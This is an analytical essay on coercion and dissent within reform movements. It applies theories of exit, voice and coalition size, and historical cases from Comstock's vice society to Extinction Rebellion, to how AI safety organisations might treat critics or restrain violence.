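Informality also makes violence harder to prevent. A group without membership rules cannot formally expel anyone, and if it has no agreed spokesperson, the public has little reason to believe a member who says an attacker did not belong to it. Freeman observed that the less structured a movement is, the less control it has over its own political actions, and that driving people out reduces this control further. A woman who left the movement embittered no longer felt responsible to the others and could do as she liked. A protest group that expels a man for talking about violence runs a similar risk, because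 his former friends lose whatever influence they had over him.

On the other hand, informal groups are bad at organising anything large. Freeman wrote that they could support or ignore formal organisations' national campaigns but could not run their own. They would therefore struggle to get a coercive law passed or to order hundreds of people to block a building.

Freeman's essay drew strong objections from anarchists. In *The Tyranny of Tyranny* (1974), Cathy Levine accused her of distorting and maligning leaderless groups. Another anarchist, Jason McQuinn, wrote that formal organisations do no better and may do worse. Freeman wrote from experience and did not count cases, so her essay is better evidence of how an informal elite can punish people than of how often it happens. She thought that friendships persist under formal rules, and that the healthiest arrangement was often a formal structure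 in which two circles of friends competed for office, because the other members could then choose between them. The printers' union had a similar arrangement in its two parties.

Michels's theory best fits individual AI safety organisations with staff and a budget, while Freeman's fits the movement as a whole. For example, nobody elected Eliezer Yudkowsky to speak for people who fear extinction, so nobody can remove him from that role.

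### Leaving and speaking up

Members who dislike what a group is doing can leave or complain. The economist Albert Hirschman called these responses exit and voice in his 1970 book *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty*, which is mostly about how each affects the other.

One of his examples was the Nigerian railway, which gave poor service even though lorries competed with it. The customers who cared most about good service, and would have complained most loudly, switched to lorries, and public money protected the railway from the lost income. A campaign group that is easy to leave may likewise lose the members who would have objected to bullying and keep those who see nothing wrong with it.

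If leaving is very hard, however, leaders can ignore complaints because they know the complainer will stay. Complaints work best when members could leave but would rather not. Hirschman called this attachment "loyalty". A loyal member puts up with problems for longer and spends that time arguing for change. Leaders also take her threat to leave more seriously because she plainly wants to stay.

Gehlbach, in *A Formal Model of Exit and Voice*, treats the relationship between leaders and members as a bargaining game. Leaving has drawbacks for members, and leaders can prevent it by changing their policies. Gaining a say in policy also has drawbacks for members, but it gives them a share of what both sides gain when nobody leaves. An institute therefore has reason to listen to a researcher it would struggle to replace, but much less reason to listen to one it could replace tomorrow and who would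 lose everything by leaving.

Shared housing makes leaving harder. A researcher who rents a room from her employer in a house she shares with colleagues could lose her income, her home and her social life in the same week if she is dismissed.

Leaders can also use exit to get rid of opposition. Hirschman pointed out that Latin American rulers had long encouraged their critics to go into exile. Other groups, such as criminal gangs, treat leaving as treason and complaining as mutiny. Hirschman expected groups that suppress both to be less durable, since their leaders get no warning that something is wrong.

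Hirschman's discussion of public evils applies especially well to people who fear extinction. Someone who stops using a railway no longer suffers from its delays, but an official who resigns from a government still has to live with the results of its policies. Hirschman had in mind American officials who privately opposed the Vietnam War but stayed in their posts. The worse a policy gets, the more its opponents inside the government may feel they have to stay to prevent something worse.

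A member of an AI safety group could reason in the same way. If she thinks the group is mishandling the most important problem in the world, she may find it hard to leave even if she has savings and another job offer, because resigning would not protect her or anyone else from the consequences. Her belief gives her a strong reason to speak up, but it also makes her easier to silence if her colleagues persuade her that criticism will damage the cause.

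### How many supporters a leader needs

Selectorate theory is about the supporters a leader needs to keep. Bueno de Mesquita, Morrow and colleagues (2002) developed a version of it in *Political Institutions, Policy Choice and the Survival of Leaders* to explain how national leaders stay in office. The selectorate, of size S, is everyone with an institutional say in choosing the leader. The winning coalition, of size W, is the smallest group of them whose support the leader needs.

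Leaders can reward supporters with public goods, which benefit everyone, or private goods, which go only to the people they choose. In an AI safety organisation, good research that anybody can use would be a public good, and jobs, grants and invitations would be private goods.

Suppose a leader has $1,000, which can either fund a public good worth $20 to each person or be divided among the supporters the leader needs. Ten supporters would get $100 each and prefer the money, while 100 supporters would get only $10 each and prefer the public good. Leaders who need few supporters therefore tend to rely on favours.

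The theory also explains why people who receive favours stay loyal. Suppose that 1,000 people have a say and that the leader hands out $10,000 in favours every year, divided equally among the winning coalition. A rival asks one of the leader's supporters to change sides. If the rival wins, the new coalition will be the same size as the old one, but the supporter might not be in it. According to the theory, her chance of a place is the size of the coalition (W) divided by the number of people who have a say (S).

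| | Leader needs 10 people | Leader needs 501 people |
|---|---|---|
| Favours each supporter receives now | $1,000 a year | about $20 a year |
| Chance of a place in the rival's coalition | 1% | 50.1% |
| Average favours after changing sides | $10 a year | about $10 a year |
| Average loss from changing sides | $990 a year | about $10 a year |

The supporter in the small coalition loses about a hundred times as much by changing sides, because she receives more now and is less likely to keep it. The rival could try to make up the difference with a large advance payment. In the large coalition, the leader would probably spend some of the money on public goods, which a supporter would still enjoy after changing sides, so her loss would be even smaller.

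This dependence would make any threat by the leader to cut off a supporter for dissent far more effective in the small coalition, although the dependence is not coercion in itself.

Loyalty also depends on the size of the selectorate, the group from which a leader can draw supporters. It is strongest when the leader needs few supporters and has many people to choose from. Suppose a charity's director needs the support of four of its seven trustees. That coalition is very small, but a trustee who backed a rival for the director's job would have a 57% chance of a place in the rival's coalition, and so has less reason to stay loyal.

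Supporters also have to believe that the favours will continue. *Political Loyalty and Leader Health* (Bueno de Mesquita and Smith, 2018) tested this using records of national leaders' illnesses and found that leaders expected to die soon were much more likely to lose power, especially where they depended on small coalitions. A funder visibly running out of money might lose its hold over grantees for the same reason.

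Clarke and Stone (2006) disputed the evidence for the wider theory, arguing in *Democracy and the Logic of Political Survival* that flawed statistical methods had exaggerated how much coalition size explains. The later study of illness tested a narrower prediction, so its result could hold even if they are right.

The model also simplifies by assuming that everyone in the selectorate has equal weight and the same tastes, that all members of the coalition receive equal favours, and that supporters do not know whom a rival would prefer to keep. The last assumption produces the 1% chance in the example, and it is doubtful in a small movement where most senior people know one another. A supporter whose close friend is challenging the leader can expect a much better chance of being kept.

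Voluntary movements differ from the model in other ways. Their members can leave more easily than citizens can leave a country. Many joined to prevent a catastrophe, so they may criticise a leader even when it costs them money. They may also criticise a leader they don't want to replace, whereas the model covers only supporters who back a rival.

Selectorate theory is least informative about the people an AI safety funder could most easily silence. A researcher with a grant has no say in who runs the foundation that pays her, so she is not part of its selectorate. If a single donor controls the foundation, the donor may not need anyone's support to stay in charge. Hirschman's question of what she would lose by leaving is a better guide to her position.

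### The trade-offs

Central control can restrain violence while making internal punishment easier. Leaders who can dismiss staff, expel members and close local branches can act quickly against someone planning an attack or someone who says the leaders are wrong. Removing those powers would protect the critic but might leave nobody able to stop the attacker. Rules about who may use the powers and who can review a decision could reduce this conflict without removing it.

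Concentrated funding creates a similar conflict, because a donor that pays for most of a movement's work can require every group it supports to stay peaceful, but can also use that power to silence a critic.

The table applies these arguments to five features of a movement. Its entries are predictions, which the history of earlier movements can test.

| Feature | Coercion it encourages | Coercion it restrains |
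|---|---|---|
| Central control | Expulsion or dismissal of critics; organised force, if the leaders favour it | Violence by members, if the leaders oppose it |
| Informality | Shunning and smears, with no way to appeal | Large blockades and successful campaigns for coercive laws, which need organisation |
| Few funders | Silencing critics by threatening their income | Violence by groups that need the funders' money |
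| Shared housing or work | Pressure on members who would lose a home, a job and friends together | Violence by a lone member, if housemates or colleagues notice the warning signs and object |
| Easy exit | Force by breakaway groups that former colleagues cannot discipline | Penalties that work only because members cannot afford to leave |

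## What happened when earlier reform movements gained the power to enforce their views?

Most organisations can do little worse to critics than expel them, but a few reform movements also gained power over outsiders. Historians have closely studied three: Anthony Comstock's campaign against obscenity, the campaign against alcohol that led to Prohibition, and the campaign against smoking. Comstock's private society made arrests itself, while the other two movements mostly got laws passed and left public officials to enforce them.

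### Anthony Comstock's private police

Comstock grew up in a strict Congregationalist family in Connecticut and moved to New York after the Civil War. Better printing had made erotica cheap, and he believed it corrupted anyone who saw it. Amy Werbel writes in a summary of her book about him (*Amy Werbel FDGA 2017*) that he came to see lust as a toxin that endangered the public. He pursued sellers of contraceptives and abortion drugs as well as pornographers.

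Anthony Comstock was an obscure Brooklyn temperance campaigner until 1872, when wealthy backers of the Young Men's Christian Association (YMCA) began supporting him. They included the metal merchant William Dodge and the soap manufacturer Samuel Colgate, according to *Comstock, Reconstruction Politics, and Moral Surveillance* (Cohen, 2025). A year later they founded the New York Society for the Suppression of Vice. Its *First Annual Report* lists a president, three vice-presidents, a treasurer and an executive committee of seven. Comstock was "Secretary and General Agent", and he kept the job until he died in 1915.

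At first Anthony Comstock had no more authority than any other citizen, so he took evidence to the police and asked for warrants. In November 1872 he persuaded federal marshals to jail Victoria Woodhull and her sister Tennessee Claflin, whose newspaper had accused a famous preacher of adultery. In March 1873 Congress passed a law he had lobbied for, now known as the Comstock Act, which banned obscene material and contraceptives from the mail. The Post Office then appointed him a special agent with the power to make arrests. In May New York's legislature chartered his Society for the Suppression of Vice, gave its agents powers of search, seizure and arrest, and awarded it half the fines from its cases.

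Private donors supported Comstock, a federal law officer, for 34 years, until the Post Office put him on a regular salary in 1907. This made him less dependent on the officials who were supposed to supervise him. The Society also received a share of the fines, which gave it a financial reason to prosecute.

In the eight months before he had these powers, Comstock claimed 39 arrests and 12 convictions or guilty pleas. In his first year with them, he destroyed 13,000 pounds of books and 200,000 pictures and sent 40 people to jail, according to Commonplace's *Searching for Smut*, another of Werbel's accounts. His career totals are less certain. American Heritage quotes a 1913 interview in which he said he had convicted enough people to fill 61 railway coaches, with 60 passengers in all but the last. Harper's Weekly printed a different tally at about the same time.

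| Origin of the figure | People | Material destroyed |
|---|---|---|
| Comstock's 1913 interview | Just under 3,660 convicted | 160 tons of "obscene literature" |
| The Society's 1914 annual report, as Werbel summarises it | Nearly 4,000 jailed | 106,000 pounds of books (53 tons) and over 3 million pictures |
| Harper's Weekly, up to 1914 | 3,697 taken to court, of whom 2,740 were convicted or pleaded guilty | Not given |

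If Harper's Weekly was right, Comstock exaggerated his convictions by about 900, probably because he counted nearly everyone he had taken to court. The 160 tons may include metal printing plates. Almost all these numbers came from Comstock or the Society, and he had a reason to make them large. In 1872 he listed his seizures in a confidential pamphlet for the YMCA while its committee was raising money for his work. His arrest records, which survive in the Library of Congress, leave little doubt that he arrested thousands of people.

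The convictions are weaker evidence of guilt than they seem. According to FIRE, an American free-speech organisation, juries often never saw the material because Comstock thought it would corrupt them. In many cases he had burned it before the trial.

Comstock could also punish people without convicting them. In 1875 he arrested a New Jersey newspaper editor and the editor's 15-year-old son for selling a bawdy poem about the preacher in the Woodhull case. Three courts declined to take the case, but the poem was destroyed anyway, at great expense to the publisher, who had printed 12,000 copies and sold about 100. Artists and museum trustees changed their plans to avoid similar trouble. Ida Craddock, one of Comstock's targets, who wrote sex manuals for married couples, killed herself in 1902 while awaiting sentence. Thirty years earlier, Comstock had bragged that five of the people he pursued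 had died during his campaign.

Officials tried to restrain Comstock almost from the start. Cohen's account shows that he never obtained the authority to inspect all United States mail, although the New York Public Library's *Vice Wars* (2017) states that he had it. When he demanded it in June 1873, New York's postmaster refused, and the Postmaster General backed the refusal. The postmaster rebuked him again in 1877, and in 1878 the Supreme Court ruled that postal officials could not open sealed letters without a warrant.

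None of this stopped Comstock from prosecuting people over private letters that the recipients or their relatives gave him. Cohen finds that such cases became more common after the Supreme Court's ruling. The officials who scolded Comstock left him in his post, and his donors kept paying him. Other people also learned to use the law. In 1889 Charles Norton, a Black resident of Baltimore, spent 30 days in jail for a letter telling a mother about her child's sexual behaviour.

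Comstock did best against people without money or connections. Hue's *Lust on Trial* (2018), an article on Werbel's book of the same name, describes how Comstock began to fail when he moved on to art schools and the owners of saloons hung with expensive paintings. Defendants and their lawyers formed groups, two of which were forerunners of the American Civil Liberties Union. Other people set up their own vice societies. Werbel writes in *Lust on Trial* that some were little more than fronts for blackmail, and that reformers increasingly wanted the police to take over the societies' work.

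The courts eventually made false arrests expensive. In 1917 Comstock's successor, John Sumner, bought a French novel from a bookseller's clerk named Raymond Halsey and showed it to a magistrate, who took no action. Sumner then took the book to a second magistrate, according to *Halsey v. New York Society for the Suppression of Vice*. Halsey was prosecuted and acquitted. He sued the Society and won, and New York's highest court upheld the judgment in 1922. A state legislator began trying to repeal the Society's powers in 1927. The Society survived, much weakened, until Sumner retired in 1950. Congress removed contraceptives from the Comstock Act only about twenty years later.

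### The Anti-Saloon League and Prohibition

Campaigners against alcohol were fighting a serious harm. Men drank away wages that their families needed, and a nineteenth-century wife often had little legal protection against a violent husband. Saloons were also bases for corrupt city politicians.

Two organisations led the campaign, and they worked very differently. The Woman's Christian Temperance Union (WCTU), founded in 1874, had about 150,000 members at its height under Frances Willard. Members belonged to local unions and sent delegates to conventions, which elected the officers. Willard encouraged them to take up many causes besides temperance, including votes for women. When she allied the union with the small Prohibition Party, Judith Ellen Foster opposed her openly and in 1889 led a breakaway group.

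The Anti-Saloon League began in Ohio in 1893. Salaried superintendents ran its state branches, and the churchgoers who gave it money had little say in policy. K. Austin Kerr argued in *Organized for Prohibition* (1985) that the League's founders had copied the modern business corporation. Its only goal was prohibition, and it would back any politician who voted for that, even one who drank. In 1905 it helped defeat Ohio's Republican governor, Myron Herrick, although other Republicans won that year, and politicians elsewhere noticed.

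Members of the WCTU could vote out leaders they disliked, but this did not make the organisation tolerant of outsiders. Mary Hunt, who ran its education department, won laws requiring schools in every state to teach about the dangers of alcohol. She also persuaded publishers to submit textbooks for her approval, and many of those books exaggerated the dangers. When the chemist Wilbur Atwater, who was not a member, reported experiments showing that the body can use alcohol as a source of energy, the WCTU attacked him, though he was right.

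The League was much better at winning national power. It began campaigning for a constitutional amendment in 1913, the states ratified one in January 1919, and Prohibition took effect a year later. The amendment banned making, selling and transporting alcoholic drink, though not drinking it. Wayne Wheeler, the League's chief lawyer, helped draft the Volstead Act, which set the penalties. He also gained great influence over the choice of enforcement agents, because Congress had exempted their jobs from the civil service rules.

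The League's responsibility for what followed varies by policy. The League clearly sought the ban and criminal penalties for those who broke it. Under the Volstead Act, a first offence of illegal sale carried up to six months in prison and a $1,000 fine. In 1929 Congress raised the maximum to five years in prison and a $10,000 fine, with the support of prohibitionists who blamed lenient sentences for the law's failure.

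Some punishments went beyond anything the League had drafted. In 1928 a Michigan court sentenced Etta Mae Miller, a mother of ten, to life imprisonment for selling liquor. The League had helped to make selling liquor a serious crime, but the life sentence came from a separate state law, aimed at habitual criminals of all kinds, that required it for a fourth felony.

The federal government poisoned industrial alcohol, and the League defended the policy. Since 1906, manufacturers had avoided the tax on spirits by adding unpleasant or toxic chemicals to alcohol meant for paint and fuel, to stop people drinking it. During Prohibition, bootleggers stole this alcohol in huge quantities and hired chemists to clean it. The Treasury responded by requiring more poison, notably methanol, which can blind or kill. Deborah Blum's Slate article *The Chemist's War* (2010) reports that poisonous alcohol killed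 about 400 people in New York City in 1926 and 700 the next year, and cites estimates that the programme had killed at least 10,000 people nationally by 1933.

The national death toll is uncertain because death certificates rarely recorded whether the alcohol was badly made moonshine or had been poisoned by manufacturers on government orders, and some victims would have died of drink in any case. But when officials made the formula more poisonous, they knew that people were drinking the treated alcohol. Wheeler argued that the government had no duty to supply drinkable alcohol when the Constitution forbade it, and called a person who drank industrial alcohol "a deliberate suicide".

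He had not ordered the poisoning, and the Treasury could have continued it without him. But his defence shifted all the blame to the victim, though the campaign had begun by treating drinkers and their families as people who needed rescue.

The League had less control over the Ku Klux Klan's raids. The Klan of the 1920s recruited heavily among white Protestants who supported Prohibition and disliked Catholic immigrants. In Williamson County, Illinois, it hired a former federal agent, S. Glenn Young, to suppress the bootlegging that local officials ignored. On 22 December 1923 federal agents deputised about 500 men, most of them Klansmen, who raided around 100 roadhouses and homes. Many of the raids that followed targeted the families of Italian miners. Fighting between the Klan and its enemies continued for more than two years, and Young and three other men died in a gunfight in January 1925.

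The national League did not plan these raids, but some of its state and local officials accepted the Klan's help. Thomas Pegram's article *Hoodwinked* (2008) examines how damaging the connection became. The WCTU's more democratic structure did not prevent ties to the Klan either. Kathleen Blee's *Women of the Klan* (1991) describes women in Indiana who were active in both organisations. The League contributed to the raids mainly through a law that required far more enforcement than Congress would pay for. Federal agents who were short of men accepted volunteers, and the Klan could supply many of them.

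Ernest Cherrington, who ran the League's publishing business, wanted the League to spend its money on persuading the public to give up drink, while Wheeler wanted it to concentrate on the law and its penalties. Wheeler's approach prevailed until he died in 1927. By then the League had less reason to persuade anyone, because a constitutional amendment is very hard to repeal.

Prohibition reduced drinking. The economists Jeffrey Miron and Jeffrey Zwiebel estimated in 1991 that consumption fell at first to about 30% of its earlier level, then recovered to 60–70%. But juries refused to convict, officials took bribes, and in the Depression governments wanted the tax revenue. In 1929 Pauline Sabin, a Republican who had supported Prohibition, founded a women's organisation to campaign for repeal. Its existence made it harder for the Woman's Christian Temperance Union to claim that it spoke for American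 women. When Congress proposed repeal in 1933, it asked special state conventions to ratify the change, bypassing the legislatures, where the Anti-Saloon League had been strongest. Prohibition ended that December, after nearly 14 years.

### Tobacco control and its dissenters

The campaign against smoking is the hardest of the three to criticise, because its central claim was correct. Studies published from 1950 onwards linked smoking to lung cancer, and later research found that lifelong smokers die about ten years early on average. Cigarette companies hid what they knew and paid for research meant to confuse the public.

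The tobacco control movement consists of medical charities, doctors, academics, local campaigners and government health agencies, and nobody runs it as a whole. Its most prominent international body is the World Health Organization (WHO), whose tobacco treaty came into force in 2005 and now covers most countries. Campaigners won higher taxes, advertising bans and smoke-free workplaces, and public officials enforced them, usually with fines. In the United States the proportion of adults who smoke fell from about 42% in 1965 to about 12% in 2022.

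These laws are coercive on a neutral definition, but they are mild compared with the Volstead Act, since adults can still buy cigarettes. Some employers went further, including the WHO, which stopped hiring smokers in 2005. Such a policy penalises people for what they do at home. Smoking at home doesn't endanger colleagues, so the policy can only be justified as a way to set an example.

Smoke-free laws depended heavily on evidence that second-hand smoke harms other people. In May 2003 the British Medical Journal published a study by James Enstrom and Geoffrey Kabat that challenged it. They focused on 35,561 people who had never smoked and whose spouses' smoking habits were known, from a group of 118,094 Californians the American Cancer Society had enrolled in 1959. Women in this group who were married to smokers died of lung cancer at 0.99 times the rate of women married to people who had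 never smoked, and of heart disease at 1.01 times the rate. Enstrom and Kabat concluded that the results did not support a causal link, though they could not rule out a small effect.

Critics' main scientific objection was that women with non-smoking husbands could still have breathed plenty of smoke, because in 1959 people smoked in offices, buses and restaurants. This would make any difference between these women and the wives of smokers look smaller than it should. The study also had little information about spouses' smoking after 1972.

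The lung cancer result conflicted with the consensus less than it seemed to. Its 95% confidence interval, the range of values reasonably compatible with the data, ran from 0.72 to 1.37. The US Surgeon General concluded in 2006 that living with a smoker raises the risk of lung cancer by 20 to 30%, which falls within that range. The heart disease result conflicted more directly, because its interval stopped at 1.08, an 8% increase, while the Surgeon General put the increase at 25 to 30%.

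The other objection was to the study's funding. A California research programme funded by cigarette taxes had supported Enstrom's work but declined to continue. He finished the study with money from the Center for Indoor Air Research, which tobacco companies funded, and the article disclosed this. Letters made public through litigation showed that he had earlier asked Philip Morris for support, saying he needed substantial funds to compete with the existing evidence. In 2006 a federal judge, Gladys Kessler, discussed the study in a ruling that found the cigarette companies had defrauded the public for decades.

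The links justified close scrutiny of the work, but readers could not tell from them whether the calculations were wrong. They also illustrate a problem for any movement whose allies control most of the research money. The programme may have had good scientific reasons to turn Enstrom down, but the industry was then an obvious place for him to seek funding, and its money gave opponents a reason to dismiss whatever he found.

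Much of the response was ordinary criticism, some of it harsh. The American Cancer Society condemned the study, and some readers demanded that the journal withdraw it. The editor, Richard Smith, refused, saying that the journal opposed smoking but favoured debate. Sheldon Ungar and Dennis Bray analysed the readers' responses in *Silencing science* (2005) and argued that many readers were trying to stop the claim from circulating rather than to refute it. A demand for retraction is not coercive in itself, since the editor can refuse, as Smith did. But a younger researcher watching the episode might well have chosen another topic.

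Michael Siegel, a public health professor, had supported smoking bans and testified against tobacco companies, so industry money cannot explain how other advocates treated him. He objected when campaign groups claimed that half an hour of second-hand smoke could put a healthy non-smoker at risk of a heart attack. By his own account, an email network for tobacco control advocates then removed him, and former colleagues shunned him. He kept his university post and went on publishing, but he lost his place in the movement's discussions, where his criticism could have done the most good.

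The same suspicions shaped the argument over e-cigarettes. Some researchers see them as a much safer substitute that could save smokers' lives, while others fear that they will addict teenagers and revive the tobacco industry. In 2017 Philip Morris International promised about $80 million a year to a new foundation for research on ending smoking, headed by Derek Yach, who had helped create the WHO's tobacco treaty. The WHO urged governments to keep away from the foundation, and the deans of 17 North American public health schools said they would refuse its money. They had good reason to distrust a cigarette company and did not stop anyone else from taking the foundation's grants, so this was closer to avoiding complicity than to coercion.

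However, a blanket rule against listening to industry-funded critics would have done damage. In 2019 the Journal of the American Heart Association published a study by Dharma Bhatta and Stanton Glantz, a leading anti-smoking researcher, that linked vaping to heart attacks. Brad Rodu, whose university research had received money from tobacco companies, noticed that many of the heart attacks had happened before the patients started vaping. The journal retracted the study in 2020.

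Dissenters on e-cigarettes have also had powerful allies. British health authorities have encouraged smokers to switch, and in 2021 fifteen past presidents of the main scientific society for nicotine research called for more attention to the benefits. The movement had no central authority, so it could not impose one position on every country or journal. Comstock's critics had no comparable alternative, because the same federal law applied to all of them.

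### What the cases have in common

Comstock and the League each left decisions to a few people whom those affected could not remove. This helps explain how they won power, but not everything they did with it. The WCTU attacked Atwater even though it elected its leaders, and tobacco control shunned Siegel even though it had no leaders to elect. Michels's theory of oligarchy is therefore a poor guide to how a movement will treat scientists who bring unwelcome results.

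The worst harms in the first two cases involved either someone whom no public body properly supervised or a government that no longer considered the harm to the people it punished. Comstock was a campaigner, investigator and arresting officer at once. Williamson County's raiders had federal authority as well as a private grudge. Nobody in tobacco control held such a position, and this probably protected smokers more than the campaigners' restraint did.

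People with little money or status suffered most. Comstock's cases succeeded against small dealers but failed against bankers, and rich drinkers could buy imported whisky while poorer ones risked drinking methanol. Influential opponents therefore had less reason to object early, and the worst abuses could continue for years before they threatened anyone a legislator knew.

Whether a movement was right about the danger made little difference to how it treated doubters. Prohibitionists were right that alcohol ruined lives, and anti-smoking campaigners were right about nearly everything important. Being right about the central claim can even make members less willing to listen to dissent, because most past critics were mistaken or dishonest and members learn to expect the same of the next critic.

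We cannot infer from these cases how often reform movements become coercive, because Comstock and Prohibition are famous for having gone badly. A fairer sample would include movements that gained similar powers and used them in ways few people now regret. The American Society for the Prevention of Cruelty to Animals (ASPCA) worked in New York at the same time as Comstock. Its *Annual Reports of American Society for Prevention of Cruelty to Animals* include a section on its "quasi governmental status" beside cases of dog beating and cockfighting. Like Comstock's society, it was a private group that prosecuted strangers for offending its moral beliefs. A historian who started with the ASPCA might have concluded that private enforcement was a sensible way to protect victims who could not complain for themselves.

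## Why did some protest movements turn to force while others did not?

Comstock and the Anti-Saloon League had police and courts to enforce their views. A protest group without such allies has to apply any force itself, for example by blocking a road or burning a building. The British campaign for women's votes allows an unusually close comparison, because two large organisations demanded the same reform from the same governments and only one set fire to houses.

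### Votes for women

Local suffrage societies founded the National Union of Women's Suffrage Societies (NUWSS) in 1897, and Millicent Fawcett became its leader. The societies ran their own affairs and sent delegates to a council, which set policy and elected the executive committee. By 1914 there were nearly 500 societies with about 50,000 members. They petitioned, lobbied and marched, all within the law. Members who wanted a tougher policy could argue for it at the council, which agreed in 1912 to help Labour candidates fight elections. Many members who were Liberals hated this, but it gave the angriest campaigners a lawful way to hurt the Liberal government.

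Emmeline Pankhurst and her daughter Christabel founded the Women's Social and Political Union (WSPU) in Manchester in 1903. It had a constitution at first, and members led by Teresa Billington-Greig wanted its annual conference to control policy. In September 1907 Emmeline Pankhurst cancelled the conference, set the constitution aside and announced a new committee she had chosen herself. Her critics met anyway on 12 October, elected their own officers and became the Women's Freedom League, a name their branches picked by referendum. In her 1914 memoir Pankhurst called the WSPU "simply a suffrage army in the field" and pointed out that nobody had to stay in it.

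By then the people most likely to challenge her had left, as Hirschman's account of exit would predict. Frederick and Emmeline Pethick-Lawrence, who had raised much of the WSPU's money and edited its newspaper, objected in 1912 to a plan for more attacks on property. The Pankhursts expelled them that October, and the couple had no conference to appeal to. In early 1914 Christabel also forced out her sister Sylvia, whose branch in the East End of London was democratic and worked closely with the labour movement.

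Serious arson began in 1912 and became a sustained campaign early the next year. The historian C. J. Bearman counted more than 300 arson and bomb attacks in 1913 and 1914. Members burned empty houses, railway stations and churches, and in February 1913 they bombed a house being built for David Lloyd George, the Chancellor of the Exchequer. Emmeline Pankhurst accepted responsibility and received a three-year sentence. She said the campaign should not endanger life, but phosphorus in letters burned postal workers, and some bombs were left where people could easily have been passing. The campaign killed at least four people, including one suffragette, and injured at least 24.

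Individual suffragettes started some of the escalations themselves. Mary Leigh and Edith New broke the windows of 10 Downing Street in 1908 without orders, and Emily Davison started setting fire to postboxes in 1911 on her own initiative. The Pankhursts could have disowned these women but adopted their tactics instead. They were also able to stop the attacks, which ended almost at once when they called off the campaign at the outbreak of war in August 1914. Members who disliked the Pankhursts' support for the war founded two breakaway groups, but neither went back to arson.

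Government repression is the main rival explanation. In 1909, prison doctors began force-feeding suffragettes who were on hunger strike. On 18 November 1910, later known as Black Friday, police beat and sexually assaulted women who were trying to reach Parliament, and the government refused to hold an inquiry. Clara Giveen joined the WSPU after seeing the violence that day, and in 1913 she helped burn the grandstand at Hurst Park racecourse. Many women concluded that breaking a window was safer than marching, because the police would arrest them quickly instead of hitting them for hours. Parliament made things worse by repeatedly coming close to passing suffrage bills and then dropping them.

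Repression probably explains why the WSPU could find volunteers for arson, but it explains less well why nobody in the organisation stopped them. Members of the Women's Freedom League also went to prison, and they had split from the Pankhursts over internal democracy, not because they were more timid. They refused to pay taxes, boycotted the 1911 census and chained themselves to a grille in the House of Commons. In 1909 two of them poured chemicals into ballot boxes at a by-election and injured an official's eye. But the League, whose members could vote on policy, rejected arson.

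The comparison with the NUWSS is weaker on this point. Its members shared the disappointment over the failed bills, but because they obeyed the law, they rarely faced the police violence and force-feeding that radicalised others. Its structure did not prevent internal disputes either. In 1915 most of its leading officers resigned after Fawcett refused to support a women's peace congress in The Hague, but the dispute did not lead to arson.

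### The Clamshell Alliance

Movements can also give members control without elections. The Clamshell Alliance, founded in 1976 to oppose a nuclear power station at Seabrook, New Hampshire, made decisions by consensus. Members belonged to small "affinity groups", which sent spokespeople to larger meetings, and a proposal could go ahead only if nobody blocked it.

The Alliance also had a nonviolence code, a set of written rules that forbade members to use or threaten force and set penalties for breaking them. People had to take training before joining an occupation, and the rules banned weapons and property damage. On 30 April 1977 more than 2,000 people occupied the Seabrook site. Police arrested 1,414 of them and held many in National Guard armouries for up to two weeks, but the protesters remained peaceful.

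The trouble started when New Hampshire's attorney general proposed that the Alliance hold a legal rally on the site and leave afterwards, instead of the larger occupation it had planned for June 1978. Local supporters feared violence and wanted to accept. The leading organisers agreed without getting the consent of all the affinity groups, and the rally drew perhaps 20,000 people. The founders had become what Freeman called an informal elite. Many members thought they had broken the group's most important rule, and a faction called Clams for Democracy accused them of running the group in private, as Barbara Epstein describes in *Political Protest and Cultural Revolution* (1991).

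The two sides also argued about whether cutting a fence was violent. Those who thought fence-cutting was acceptable formed a separate coalition, which tried to enter the site with wire cutters in October 1979. Police and National Guardsmen drove them back with clubs and tear gas.

Any member of the Clamshell Alliance could in principle stop an escalation by refusing consent. The same rule made it very hard to accept a compromise quickly, and when the organisers accepted one anyway, they lost the authority to restrain anyone. Nobody could stop the fence-cutters once they had left the Alliance, though they went no further than cutting fences. Consensus worked better in California, where the Abalone Alliance copied the Clamshell model. Its 1981 blockade of the Diablo Canyon nuclear plant led to about 1,900 arrests without turning violent.

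### Earth First! and the Earth Liberation Front

Five American conservationists, including Dave Foreman, started Earth First! in 1980 because they thought the large environmental organisations compromised too much. It had a journal and an annual gathering but no formal membership, so it could not expel anyone. Foreman published a manual on sabotage in 1985. Some activists hammered metal spikes into trees to make them dangerous to cut, and usually warned the timber companies, hoping they would leave the trees alone.

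In May 1987 a saw at a mill in Cloverdale, California, hit a spike in a log and shattered, breaking the jaw of a young worker named George Alexander. Investigators never proved who put the spike there, and it may not have been an Earth First! activist. In 1990 Judi Bari, an organiser in northern California who wanted to work with loggers, persuaded her local groups to renounce tree spiking. Activists elsewhere did not have to do the same, and some refused.

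A month after the announcement, a bomb exploded in Bari's car and badly injured her. The police arrested her and her passenger, Darryl Cherney, on suspicion of carrying the bomb, but prosecutors never charged them. In 2002 a jury awarded the pair $4.4 million because FBI agents and Oakland police had violated their rights. Despite the bombing and arrests, Bari's group went ahead with a summer of nonviolent protests, which suggests that repression does not reliably make activists violent.

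The Earth Liberation Front (ELF) grew out of Earth First! in Britain in 1992. Some activists wanted Earth First! to focus on public protest and leave sabotage to people acting secretly under another name. Anyone who followed a short set of guidelines could use that name. The guidelines told them to damage companies that profited from destroying nature and to take precautions against hurting people or animals. The idea spread to the United States, and in 2002 the FBI estimated that the ELF and a similar animal rights network had committed more than 600 crimes since 1996 and caused over $43 million in damage.

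The ELF's arsonists killed no one in the United States, which suggests that a shared rule can influence people even when nobody enforces it. But nobody could check the arsonists' judgement. In 2001 a cell burned down a horticulture centre at the University of Washington because its members believed that a scientist there, Toby Bradshaw, was genetically engineering poplar trees. He had bred the trees by ordinary crossing, and the fire also destroyed other people's research, including work on endangered plants. The next year an anonymous statement in the ELF's name included a pledge to "no longer hesitate to pick up the gun". No shooting followed, but the ELF had no leader who could withdraw the threat.

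### Extinction Rebellion and the Heathrow drones

Extinction Rebellion, a climate group that began in London in 2018, tried to give local groups freedom while holding them all to a rule against violence. Any group could act in its name if it accepted its ten principles, which included nonviolence and decentralisation. In April 2019 its members blocked several sites in central London for more than a week. Police made over 1,000 arrests, and the protesters stayed peaceful.

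In late May the press reported a proposal within Extinction Rebellion to close Heathrow airport by flying drones nearby, first for a day in June and then for up to ten days in July. Supporters said they would give plenty of warning, so no aircraft would be in danger. Many members objected. Some thought the plan was too risky, and others thought that ruining family holidays would turn the public against the movement. Extinction Rebellion consulted its local groups and dropped the plan in June.

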